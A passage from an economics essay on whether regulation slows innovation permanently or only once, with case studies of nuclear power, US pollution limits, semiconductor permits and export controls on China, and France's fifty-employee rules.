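Requirements that changed during construction raised costs further. The Energy Information Administration estimated that, other things equal, real overnight costs rose by about 9 percent for each year later that construction began. It attributed the increase to the combined effect of tighter rules and growing experience, so any savings from experience were smaller than the costs added by the rules.

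### Would AI rules follow the same course?

Opponents of AI regulation often cite nuclear power as a warning. Some supporters of a long pause in AI development cite it as an encouraging precedent, because nuclear power stalled while the rest of the economy kept growing.

AI differs from nuclear power in ways that make the same outcome less likely. A developer can often add a test or a filter to a finished AI model without training it again, so a rule change adds little work unless it requires retraining. Regulators also have less reason to demand changes to existing models. A reactor runs for decades, so the NRC could not leave a safety problem to be fixed in the next generation of reactors. Developers replace their most capable models much more quickly, so regulators could apply a new rule only to the next model.

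Repeated building is also harder to stop in AI than in nuclear power. A utility that gave up on reactors could build coal plants and sell the same electricity, but AI developers have no equally good substitute for better models. If one country's rules became too costly, customers might switch to foreign models. Developers in that country could then lose practice in building frontier models, while progress continued elsewhere.

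The nuclear analogy fits better where a regulator can withhold approval of a finished model, as some bills now before Congress would allow. A developer that has spent heavily on training would be in the same position as a utility with a finished reactor, and might agree to almost any informal request rather than wait. AI data centres are an even closer match, because they are large construction projects that often depend on borrowed money.

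Regulators could avoid much of this problem by fixing a model's requirements when its training begins. But if they discovered a danger during training, they could not act on it until the next model.

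## Pollution limits on existing industries

Most of the factories and power stations that had to meet America's pollution limits in the 1970s were already running. Their owners could often comply by adding a filter or buying cleaner fuel, while a utility with a half-built reactor had to redesign it. The main pollution laws were the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 and 1977 and the Clean Water Act of 1972. Economic growth slowed in the same decade, and economists have long argued about how much of the slowdown the new limits caused.

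### How a limit lowers measured productivity

A company can respond to a pollution limit in three ways, as Jorgenson and Wilcoxen explain in *Environmental Regulation and U.S. Economic Growth* (1990). It can switch to cleaner inputs, as electric utilities did by replacing high-sulphur coal with low-sulphur coal. It can install equipment that cleans up the waste, such as an electrostatic precipitator, which removes soot from smoke. Or it can redesign its production process to pollute less.

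Complying with pollution limits usually costs a company money without adding to what it sells. Economists measure a factory's productivity by dividing its output by its labour, capital and other inputs. Cleaner air doesn't count as output, so measured productivity falls even if the public gains more from the clean air than the factory loses.

Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, describe this with a simple production function. In slightly different notation, it is

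Q = A (uL)^α (vK)^(1−α)

Here Q is output, A is the factory's technology, L is its labour and K is its capital. The shares u and v are the parts of the labour and capital that go into the product rather than into compliance, and α sets the weight of labour relative to capital. Dividing output by all the labour and capital the factory pays for gives its measured productivity:

A u^α v^(1−α)

If a limit takes up 3 percent of both labour and capital, measured productivity drops by 3 percent, then grows as fast as A. The limit would slow growth for longer only if it took a bigger share every year or held back A.

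*Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues, 1995) lists several ways in which limits could do more harm than this. Spending on abatement may crowd out other investment. Many rules exempt old plants and set strict standards for new ones, so companies have a reason to keep inefficient plants running. Those plants eventually wear out, so this too should end in a level effect, though it could take decades.

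Rules that require the "best available control technology" could have a more lasting effect. If a company invents a cheaper way to cut emissions, the regulator may respond by tightening its limit, so the company has little reason to invent one. This could slow progress in pollution control for as long as the rule lasts. A tax on pollution or a market in emission permits avoids the problem, because the company saves money whenever it finds a cheap way to pollute less.

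### The productivity slowdown of the 1970s

American output grew by 3.7 percent a year from 1947 to 1973 but only 2.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1985. Oil prices rose in the later period, which makes the effect of the new pollution limits hard to isolate.

Electric utilities faced some of the heaviest burdens. In *Environmental regulations and productivity growth*, Gollop and Roberts (1983) measured how tightly sulphur limits constrained each utility, based on how severe the limit was, how strictly regulators enforced it and how much the utility would have emitted without it. Between 1973 and 1979 the limits cut productivity growth at constrained utilities by 0.59 percentage points a year, mainly because the utilities had to burn more low-sulphur fuel, which was more expensive. After six years, this left their productivity about 3.5 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. A utility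 can switch fuels only once, so the loss probably stopped growing when the switch was complete, but the study ends too early to show this.

Jaffe and colleagues collected estimates of how much of the fall in productivity growth was due to environmental rules.

| Industries | Years | Share of the fall due to environmental rules |
|---|---|---|
| Electric utilities | 1973–79 | 44% |
| Paper | 1970–80 | 30% |
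| All business | 1972–75 | 16% |
| 240 manufacturing industries | 1973–78 | 12% |
| Chemicals; stone, clay and glass; iron and steel | 1970–80 | 10–12% |

The estimate for 240 manufacturing industries comes from a 1987 study by the economist Wayne Gray. Including workplace safety rules, which arrived in the same years, brought Gray's total for regulation to about 30 percent of the slowdown. Pollution limits were therefore a secondary cause of the slowdown in most industries. Ferris, Garbaccio and colleagues (2017), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulation on the U.S. Economy*, similarly describe the national economic effects found in early studies as measurable but not severe.

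These estimates all stop by 1980, so they can't show whether the loss was temporary. *OSHA, EPA regulations, and productivity in U.S. manufacturing industries*, a conference paper, repeated Gray's analysis with later data to test whether productivity fell mainly because industries were adjusting to the rules or because they had to keep obeying them. The effect was smaller or less significant in later periods, which suggests that much of the loss came from adjustment. But the paper relies on industry averages, and its author acknowledges that not everyone accepts these as evidence.

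Data on individual plants can show whether limits disrupt production beyond the direct cost of abatement. In a simple production function, abatement only diverts inputs, so each dollar spent on it should reduce output by one dollar. Gray and Ronald Shadbegian estimated in 1993 that each dollar reduced output by three to four dollars. In 1994 they found that this result came largely from errors in the data. They had divided each plant's abatement spending by its value added, and had also used value added to calculate its productivity. A plant that reported too little value added therefore looked both unproductive and heavily burdened. When they corrected for this, the loss fell to about $1.50 per dollar. When they compared each plant only with itself over time, the loss was not significantly more than one dollar.

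### A level effect that looks like a slowdown

Jorgenson and Wilcoxen estimated the effect of pollution limits on the whole American economy. Their model divides the economy into 35 industries, and its households look ahead when they decide how much to save. They simulated the economy with and without the limits and found that the limits slowed growth by 0.19 percentage points a year between 1974 and 1985. In the long run, the limits lowered output by 2.59 percent and had no further effect on growth.

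Growth slows during the adjustment because pollution rules reduce investment. The rules make a new factory or truck more expensive without making it more productive, so each dollar saved buys less production capacity. The return on investment falls, and households save less. The stock of capital then grows more slowly until equipment is scarce enough to restore the old rate of return. By then the economy has about 3.7 percent less capital than it would have had without the rules, but it grows at its normal rate again. In the simulation, most of the adjustment takes about two decades.

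Jorgenson and Wilcoxen also simulated each type of burden separately.

| Burden | Reduction in yearly growth, 1974–85 (percentage points) | Long-run loss of output |
|---|---|---|
| Running abatement equipment and buying cleaner fuel | 0.034 | 0.73% |
| Abatement equipment for new plants | 0.074 | 1.29% |
| Adding equipment to old plants | 0.026 | none |
| Emission controls on vehicles | 0.051 | 0.75% |
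| All together | 0.191 | 2.59% |

The individual losses do not add up to the total, partly because the running costs include some spending on equipment.

Adding pollution-control equipment to old plants took as much as 3 percent of all American investment in the mid-1970s, money that could otherwise have built new capacity. Once the plants had the equipment, this spending stopped and the economy caught up with its earlier growth path.

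Treating the slowdown of 1974–85 as a growth-rate effect and extending it for fifty years would give a loss of about 9 percent, more than three times the long-run loss in the model. Most of the long-run loss had already occurred by 1985. Jaffe and colleagues put the shortfall in that year at about 1.7 percent, and twelve years of growth at the lower rate would give about 2.3 percent.

However, the simulation is not evidence that pollution limits had only a level effect. In the model, available working time determines the long-run size of the economy, so any fixed burden would produce a level effect. Jorgenson and Wilcoxen also assumed that abatement's share of costs would stay at its 1983 level, which rules out a ratchet.

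Estimates of the temporary slowdown also depend on the method. Edward Denison of the Brookings Institution estimated that pollution controls slowed growth by only 0.07 percentage points a year between 1973 and 1982. He did not account for differences between industries or for how lower saving and investment add to the loss over time.

Congress did tighten the limits again. Jorgenson and Wilcoxen (1993), in *The Economic Impact of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990*, estimated that the new amendments would eventually reduce output by a further 0.6 percent. If Congress passed a law of that size every fifteen years, the losses would accumulate, but they would lower growth by an average of only 0.04 percentage points a year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expected the direct cost of its rules to rise from 2.1 percent of GDP in the early 1990s to nearly 2.6 percent by 2000, which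 implies a similar drag on growth.

### Factories under the Clean Air Act

Greenstone and colleagues avoided having to separate the effects of pollution limits and oil prices by comparing factories in the same years. Since 1978 the EPA has decided every year whether each American county meets national standards for several pollutants, including ozone, sulphur dioxide and carbon monoxide. A polluter that builds or expands in a county that fails a standard must achieve the lowest possible emissions regardless of cost and offset them with a larger cut elsewhere in the county. Existing polluters in these counties face more inspections and stricter limits than polluters in clean counties.

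The study used nearly 1.2 million yearly records of manufacturing plants from 1972 to 1993. It compared the same plant in years with stricter and looser rules, which was possible because counties move in and out of compliance. It also compared polluting plants with clean ones in the same county to remove the effect of local booms and recessions.

Polluting plants produced 2.6 percent less from the same inputs when their county failed a standard for a pollutant they emitted. Productivity fell by about 17 percent at plants making organic chemicals but did not change significantly in several other industries.

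The true loss was probably larger, because the data record sales rather than physical output. A plant that raises its prices to cover the cost of cutting pollution can keep its sales up while producing less. Greenstone and colleagues could check this for ready-mixed concrete, because the census records how many cubic yards each plant makes. Concrete plants in counties that failed a standard raised their prices by 2.7 percent. Their sales per unit of input barely changed, but their physical output per unit of input fell by an estimated 3.3 percent, which was not statistically significant.

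The estimate of 2.6 percent also leaves out the plants that closed. In an average year 3.7 percent of plants shut down, and the stricter rules raised that rate by about 0.4 percentage points for polluters. Adjusting for prices and closures raised the estimated loss to 4.8 percent, or about $21 billion a year in 2010 dollars, which was 8.8 percent of manufacturing profits.

The loss also grew over time. Among plants at least three years old, productivity was 1.7 percent lower counting only the effect of the current year's status, and 3.1 percent lower counting the effects of the previous two years as well. Two earlier years are too few to show whether the loss would level off, but the gradual increase is consistent with a level effect, because plants often need more than a year to negotiate permits and install equipment. The comparison would miss any slowdown that affected clean and polluting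 plants alike.

### Can strict limits speed up innovation?

In 1991 the business economist Michael Porter argued that strict environmental rules could make companies more competitive. He reasoned that companies overlook many ways to cut waste, and that a strict rule forces them to look. In a 1995 paper, he and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed rules could lead to innovations that cover part or all of the cost of compliance.

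Economists divide this argument, known as the Porter hypothesis, into a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that a rule leads to more innovation of the kind it favours, such as better filters. The strong form is that the gains from this innovation exceed the cost of complying with the rule, so the regulated companies become more productive.

The evidence for the weak form is good. Jean Lanjouw and Ashoka Mody found that patents for environmental technology rose one to two years after compliance costs did. Catalytic converters, which clean car exhaust, are surely better than they would have been without limits on car emissions. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah report that recent studies find a moderate positive effect of environmental rules on green innovation.

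The European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, provides a cleaner test. It requires large industrial sites to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit but exempts many smaller ones, so Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre (2016) could compare regulated companies with similar companies outside the system. They found that the market raised low-carbon patenting by the regulated companies by as much as 10 percent. Most low-carbon patents came from companies outside the system, so the increase for Europe as a whole was less than 1 percent.

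The design of the rules also seems to matter. *The Impact of "Green Regulation" on Firms' Innovation* (Mora-Sanguinetti, Peñasco and Spruk, 2025), published by the Banque de France, counted national and regional environmental rules in Spain between 2008 and 2022. National rules were associated with more innovation by companies, while regional rules had mixed or negligible effects. When both levels of government issued rules, innovation rose by less than under national rules alone. The paper suggests that overlapping or conflicting rules cancel some of the benefit. But it counts rules rather than measuring how strict they are, and national rules reach the whole country at once, so their effect is hard to separate from other changes in Spain.

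### The strong form

Most economists doubt the strong form because it requires companies to keep missing profitable improvements that they find only when regulated. Managers miss some opportunities, but regulators are unlikely to know more about a factory than the people who run it.

Individual cases give the strong form some support. Anthony Barbera and Virginia McConnell studied five polluting industries in the 1970s. In two of them, environmental rules led companies to methods that lowered ordinary production costs, but the savings did not cover the direct cost of abatement.

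Greenstone and colleagues found that productivity rose at plants in counties that failed the carbon monoxide standard. The gain came mostly from oil refineries, and it disappeared when the researchers narrowed their definition of a heavy polluter enough to exclude refineries. Sulphur dioxide rules lowered productivity at the same refineries, so the overall effect on their productivity was close to zero.

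Rules can also raise an industry's average productivity by forcing its least productive plants to close. A 1980 study by the Office of Technology Assessment suggests that this happened in the American steel industry. The gain from each closure occurs only once.

The broadest test, by Silvia Albrizio, Tomasz Kozluk and Vera Zipperer (2017), used an index of how strict environmental policy was in a group of OECD countries. In the most technologically advanced countries, industry productivity grew faster for a short time after the rules tightened. The gain was smaller for industries further behind the world leaders. Among individual companies, only the most advanced gained, while productivity growth slowed for roughly the least productive third. A short period of faster growth is a positive level effect, so even the favourable results do not show that strict rules raise growth permanently.

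Advanced companies may also have gained for reasons other than the rules. They can more easily afford new equipment, and they may have been about to buy it anyway.

### Whether green patents displaced others

More green patents do not necessarily mean more innovation, because the engineers who produced them might otherwise have invented something else. Suppose 10 percent of researchers work on clean technology, and a rule raises this to 15 percent without increasing the total number of researchers. In the model from the first section, with λ = 1 and φ = 0, clean technology eventually reaches a level 50 percent higher than it would have without the rule, and all other technology ends up 5.6 percent lower. In the long run, both grow at the same rate as before.

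The carbon market seems to have added patents without displacing many others. Calel and Dechezleprêtre found that regulated companies did not patent less in other fields, and that patenting by companies outside the system did not change. But the added patents were few compared with all European patenting, so a small loss spread over thousands of other companies would have been very hard to detect.

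Studies of investment have had mixed results. Adam Rose, cited by Jaffe and colleagues, found that companies cut other investment by less than a dollar for each extra dollar they spent on pollution control. Gray and Shadbegian found that in some industries, such as pulp and paper, plants that invested more in pollution control also invested more in production. This may only mean that companies installed filters when they were modernising a plant anyway.

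As with a broad relaxation of medical device rules, a rule that affects much of the economy should cause more displacement. The displacement should shrink over time if higher pay draws more people into engineering.

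## Limits on factories, materials and equipment: semiconductors

A company can sell a new computer chip without asking any regulator to approve it. Rules affect the industry through its factory sites, hazardous chemicals and specialised equipment. Most of these rules protect the environment, and any harm to innovation is a side effect. Since 2022, however, the United States has also restricted sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China in order to slow the Chinese industry.

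The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covers an earlier version of the paper, reports that research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year. This fits the model in the first section, since with φ = 0.8 and growth (g) of 35 percent a year, each researcher's contribution to growth should shrink by (1 − φ)g, or 7 percent a year.

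Chip companies have therefore kept up the pace by expanding their research every year. If a rule cut their research effort by a tenth once and effort then kept growing at 7 percent a year, chips would end up about a year and a half behind. If a rule stopped research effort from growing at all, growth in chip density would fall from 35 percent a year to about 21 percent within ten years and keep falling.

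### Late factories

In *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), John VerWey of Georgetown University compared how long chip factories, or fabs, took from the start of construction to production between 1990 and 2020. The average was 584 days in Japan, 620 in South Korea, 654 in Taiwan, 701 in China and 736 in the United States. American fabs became slower to build, taking 665 days in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s.

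These figures can't show how much of the difference is due to permits, because they only measure time from the start of construction. An American company usually needs an air pollution permit before it breaks ground, and the figures leave out that wait. American builders also had less practice, since companies started fewer than half as many fabs in the 2010s as in the 1990s.

Subsidies added another review, because federal agencies have to study the environmental effects of projects they fund. A full study took about four and a half years on average in the 2010s. Congress appropriated $52.7 billion for the American chip industry in August 2022, according to *Collateral Damage*, a report from the think tank CSIS. In October 2024 Congress exempted some subsidised fabs from the review, including those that began construction by the end of that year. Many of the largest projects were already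 under way, so the exemption probably did more to prevent interruptions than to bring forward opening dates. Exempted fabs still needed other environmental permits.

American fabs took 253 days longer to build in the 2010s than in the 1990s. That would make each new generation of chips about eight months late, but the delay would not normally grow from one generation to the next, because engineers can develop the next manufacturing process while a fab is being built. A company with several sites can also overlap construction.

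A delay costs more if it makes the fab miss a product generation. Phone and computer makers plan their launches years ahead and give the order to a rival if a fab isn't ready. Suppose a chipmaker earns most of its profit on a new process in the first two years, before competitors catch up. An eight-month delay takes away a third of that period, much as a long trial uses up a drug's patent life. The chipmaker then has less money for research and less production experience to learn from. If it falls so far behind that it gives up on leading-edge chips, a delay of months causes it a permanent loss, although the world's chips may improve as fast as before because rivals in other countries carry on.

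### Limits on chemicals

Chipmakers use fluorinated gases to etch circuits and clean their equipment, and many of these gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. In 1999 the industry's international trade council promised to cut emissions of the most damaging ones to at least 10 percent below mid-1990s levels by 2010. It later reported a cut of 32 percent. Companies switched to cleaning gases that break down more completely in use, and installed equipment that destroys what is left.

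Chip density kept rising at about its usual pace during those years. This is weak evidence that the limits were harmless, because there was no unregulated chip industry for comparison and companies were also hiring more researchers. The promise covered emissions of the gases rather than their use, so engineers could keep using any chemical if they captured or destroyed the waste. Regulators have also made exceptions. The European Union's 2014 law on fluorinated gases, for example, exempted gases used to etch chips from its quotas.

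If a government banned a chemical with no substitute, companies could not comply by adding a filter. No government has yet banned a chemical essential to chipmaking, but American controls have cut off China's access to essential machines.

### Export controls on China

American suppliers need a licence to sell to any company on the Commerce Department's Entity List, and the department usually denies it. It listed Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company that also designs chips, in May 2019, and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, in December 2020. In October 2022 the government restricted sales of advanced AI chips and some chipmaking equipment to China as a whole. It tightened these controls in October 2023 and December 2024, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

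The government also changed its goal. American policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead, on a sliding scale. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the country should instead keep "as large of a lead as possible", as CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* recounts. The old goal would have a level effect, holding China at a roughly constant lag, while the new one calls for a growth-rate effect.

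The controls work mainly by keeping advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, out of China. Without them, SMIC has to print the finest patterns in several passes, which is slower and more expensive and makes errors more likely. Epoch AI, a research group, expects SMIC to be limited to transistors of about the 5-nanometre class until at least the end of the decade. Leading manufacturers elsewhere already make 3-nanometre chips.

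Chinese companies softened the early effect of the export controls by buying what they still could. *Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China*, a report from the South Korean research institute KIEP, found that China's imports of chipmaking equipment fell by 32.5 percent after October 2022, while Dutch exports to China rose. Chinese companies also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips rely on, before controls on it took effect around the end of 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so a study using 2025 data would underestimate the effect of the memory controls.

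### Whether the gap is widening

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips and Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also weaker, so its total output is equivalent to about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model, while Nvidia's is equivalent to 23 million. Whether the gap is widening or narrowing depends on the measure.

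| Measure | American or Taiwanese lead in 2026 | Expected change |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimetre | 2 times | Constant until 2030 |
| Arithmetic speed per chip | About 7 times | Widens to about 17.5 times in 2027 |
| Lag in chip performance | About 4 years | Constant at 3 to 4 years until 2030 |
| Usable high-bandwidth memory, counting only Chinese-made memory for Huawei | 73 times | Closes to 11 times in 2028 |
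| Computing power produced, counting only Chinese-made memory for Huawei | About 200 times | Closes to about 100 times in 2028 |
| Computing power produced, counting all memory | About 25 times | Probably widens as stockpiles run out |

The transistor densities of SMIC and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, are growing at the same rate, as they would under a level effect. At the industry's old pace of 35 percent a year, a twofold gap in density would be a lag of two years. Density now improves much more slowly, rising by only about 12 percent per layer between Nvidia's 2026 and 2028 chips according to Epoch, so the same gap is a much longer lag.

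Huawei's lag behind Nvidia in chip performance is constant in years, while the ratio between their chips' performance is widening. If Huawei is four years behind and Nvidia's chips are seven times as fast, Nvidia has improved by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If Huawei is still four years behind when the ratio reaches 17.5, Nvidia has improved by a factor of about 2 a year. Nvidia's rate of improvement has risen, partly because it puts more silicon in each package, and Huawei is following the same path four years later.

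The effect on total output comes closest to a lasting slowdown. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei would make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028, barely more than it will make in 2026 with stockpiled and smuggled memory. Nvidia's output would roughly double each year over the same period. But Huawei's output could recover quickly after that, because Chinese memory makers are expanding. In an optimistic scenario, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

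These gaps also include whatever lead American and Taiwanese companies would have had without the controls. SMIC was behind TSMC before 2022, and nobody can observe how fast it would have caught up otherwise. Some of the figures are forecasts that depend on Huawei's published plans and on uncertain estimates of smuggling.

The controls have also redirected Huawei's research. Since SMIC cannot print smaller transistors, Huawei plans to stack two layers of circuits, and much of the equipment for bonding the layers falls outside the controls. Huawei reports that stacking raised the density of its 2026 phone chip by 54 percent. Large AI chips are harder to stack because a bigger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that a defect rate that spoils 30 percent of phone-sized pieces would spoil 88 percent of the largest ones. Both layers have to work, so only about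 1 percent of the large stacks would be usable. Huawei plans to start stacking its AI chips in 2030, two years after Nvidia.

### Data centres and AI models

A chip shortage should be visible in the size of data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's largest, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite images and estimated that the buildings could supply 286 megawatts of power to computers. They then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips were probably inside.

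They estimate that the Horinger site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, and they expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028. The main chip at Horinger is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, compared with 2.5 for Nvidia's B200 and B300.

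Huawei's chips also do less work per unit of electricity. China has plenty of power, so this matters less than the shortage of chips, but the gap may grow. Nvidia claims its newest systems deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation.

Chinese AI companies have found Huawei's chips easier to use for running models than for training them. When the AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that the attempt delayed the model and that DeepSeek still ran most of its services on Western hardware. By December 2026, according to the news site TechNode, DeepSeek said Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for one of its models. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's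 AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented computing power at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is more than Huawei's whole output for the year.

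Partly for this reason, Chinese AI models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, says it was previously three to six months. He adds that in November 2026 the American government and AI companies moved to stop Chinese developers from smuggling chips, renting them abroad and training on the outputs of American models. A gap of months may still matter a great deal in AI, although growing compute shortens many delays.

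### Lost sales and research

Studies of individual companies can, in principle, separate the effect of export controls from older differences between the countries. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared 149 Chinese companies on the Entity List with similar companies that were not on it. The companies on the list lost 58 percent of their revenue on average, a third of their employees and 36 percent of their assets, but they didn't become noticeably more likely to go bankrupt.

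The loss of revenue grew from 35 percent in the first year to 82 percent in the fifth. Taken literally, this means that listed companies' sales shrank by about 27 percent a year relative to their peers after the first year, a strong growth-rate effect. But the five-year figure comes only from companies listed before 2020, which may have lost more revenue from the start. The sample also leaves out companies that stopped reporting within three years of listing, and the study doesn't cover the product controls of October 2022.

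Lower sales do not necessarily mean less innovation. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of products with military uses. Officials proposed restricting 77 types of product but dropped 18 after a review. The paper compares Chinese companies that had imported restricted products with those that had imported only the dropped ones.

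Imports of the restricted products from the United States fell by about 90 percent, and companies replaced only some of them with imports from other countries. The companies' research spending then rose by 49 percent and their patent applications by 41 percent. Among Chinese suppliers of similar products, patent applications in the restricted technologies more than quadrupled. The increase in patenting lasted at least six years, until the data ended. With closer matching of companies, the rise in patents was statistically significant but the rise in research spending was not.

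Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, found that patent applications by companies on the Entity List instead fell by 9.9 percent, or by 14 percent after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Other listed companies, if anything, patented more.

The two results may be compatible. The 2007 rule cut companies off from products, which gave them a reason to invent replacements. The Entity List also disrupted collaboration with American inventors, which is harder to replace at home. Albertson and colleagues cite other studies of the Entity List that found listed companies increased their research and patenting, so the results also depend on the sample and method. None of these studies shows whether Chinese companies' technology caught up. Even a lasting rise in patenting would probably have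 only a level effect.

The controls also cost American companies money, which could slow the leaders. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that when the government restricted sales to a Chinese customer, the share prices of its American suppliers fell by 2.5 percent on average, a total loss of $130 billion. The suppliers' revenue, profits and employment fell, and they did not find replacement customers within three years. Many also stopped selling to Chinese companies that were not on any list, probably because they feared breaking the rules by accident. Their Chinese customers found new suppliers in China and bought more from existing suppliers outside the United States.

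*Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) models a complete halt in chip sales to China. It estimates that American companies would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year, and argues that this would reduce their research budgets. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), CSIS looked at thirty companies after the actual controls and found no harm to innovation. The boom in demand for AI chips may have hidden a loss, since Nvidia could sell elsewhere nearly everything it could not sell in China.

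### Whether the controls can keep working

History gives some reason to expect the effect of export controls to fade. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a review of studies that found no substantial evidence that Cold War export controls had much effect on Soviet technology. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) argues that performance gaps due to export controls rarely last, and notes that Chinese memory makers are catching up quickly. Chinese AI companies that have to use Huawei's chips also help Huawei find and fix faults in its software.

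Today's export controls cover machines that are unusually hard to copy. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Epoch AI forecasts that China will stay three to four years behind, and this forecast already assumes a great deal of Chinese progress. It implies a level effect on chip performance until 2030, although American officials wanted a growing lead.

The United States has had to tighten its controls repeatedly to keep even a constant lead, because Chinese companies keep finding other ways to get chips. If the United States stopped closing loopholes, China's supply of computing power could recover much faster than its ability to make chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.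 China's chipmakers would still lack the lithography machines, and they might lose customers to Nvidia.

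## Fixed compliance costs: banks, listed companies and apps

A chip company that sells abroad has to work out which of its products and customers need an export licence. The legal work may cost a start-up about as much as it costs a company a hundred times its size. A rule that costs every company €500,000 a year takes 10 percent of revenue at a company with €5 million in sales and 0.01 percent at one with €5 billion.

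Fixed compliance costs deter newcomers most, because founders have to pay them before they know whether their product will sell. Suppose 1,000 founders a year have ideas whose expected profits, before launch costs, are spread evenly between zero and €10 million. If launching costs €2 million, 800 of them go ahead. If a rule adds €1 million to that cost, the number falls to 700 a year and stays there for as long as the rule lasts.

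The harm from losing those 100 products depends on how well the founders predict success. If they predict it perfectly, the rule stops only the least valuable ideas, but if they are mostly guessing, it also stops some that would have been hits.

A permanent fall in the number of newcomers can still be a level effect. A market that each year gains 100 products and loses 5 percent of its existing ones settles at 2,000 products. If a rule cuts arrivals to 80 a year, the market settles at 1,600. The result differs if each product makes the next one easier to invent, as in growth models where φ is close to 1.

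Lawmakers often exempt small companies from costly rules. Several recent AI laws, for example, exempt developers below a revenue threshold. An exemption protects newcomers but gives a company just below the threshold a reason not to grow.

### The French fifty-employee threshold

Before 2018, a French company that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council, spend a minimum amount on training and share profits with its workers, as Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2021) describe in *Regulation chills minor (but not radical) technological innovations*. It also had to agree a plan with the labour ministry before it could dismiss workers collectively.

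In their main study, Aghion and colleagues matched the tax records of 182,347 French companies to patents filed between 1994 and 2007. The companies had between 10 and 100 employees when they entered the data. The share of companies with a patent rose almost in a straight line with size, but dropped suddenly just below 50 employees. Above 50 it rose again, more gently.

The companies just below the threshold may have been less ambitious to begin with. To check, the researchers looked at how companies responded when their export markets grew. For example, a company selling cars to China in 2000 benefited from China's later boom in car buying, which it had not caused. Among 20,640 manufacturers that exported, a 10 percent increase in market size raised patenting by about 1.1 percent two years later. Larger companies generally responded more strongly, but those with 45 to 49 employees responded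 much less than expected for their size. This result held after the researchers allowed for each company's own trend in patenting.

The researchers then built a model to estimate the effect on the whole economy. A company in the model is a collection of product lines, and each successful innovation adds a line. The rules act like a tax, τ, on all the profits of companies above the threshold. Compared with a small company far below the threshold, the rate of innovation per line is

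(1 − τ)² for companies above the threshold

(1 − mτ)² for companies one line short of it

where m is the number of lines at which a company reaches 50 employees. The exponent reflects how strongly innovation responds to expected profit. The estimated tax is 2.6 percent, and m is about 14. If a company one line short of the threshold innovates, it gains the profits of one line but starts paying the tax on all of them, which cancels about 37 percent of the gain. It therefore innovates about 60 percent less per line than a small company does. Companies above the threshold innovate only 5 percent less, but there are many more of them.

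In the published version of the study, the rules lower total innovation by 5.7 percent, slightly more than the 5.4 percent in the working paper. About four-fifths of the loss comes from less innovation per company, and only about a tenth from fewer new companies. The rules therefore work largely as a proportional burden. Some of the costs rise with company size, since the works council's budget must be at least 0.3 percent of payroll.

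The estimate is uncertain because the size of the tax is inferred from how much less steeply patenting rises with size above the threshold. The slope is about 5 percent gentler there, but that difference is smaller than its standard error. When the researchers drew 100,000 random values to allow for this, the middle half of the results ranged from a loss of 1 percent to one of 10.5 percent. The evidence is stronger for manufacturers that export, where the slopes and the responses to demand both imply a loss of 14 to 15 percent.

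In the model, the threshold slows French growth from about 1.7 to 1.6 percent a year for as long as it remains in force. This follows from an assumption, also made in Romer's model, that an innovation adds the same percentage to productivity however advanced the technology already is. If φ is instead −2, Jones's estimate for the American economy, the same 5.7 percent burden would eventually leave technology about 1.9 percent below the level it would otherwise have reached, with long-run growth unchanged. The French evidence comes from comparing companies of different sizes in the same years, so it cannot show which assumption is right.

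### Minor and radical inventions

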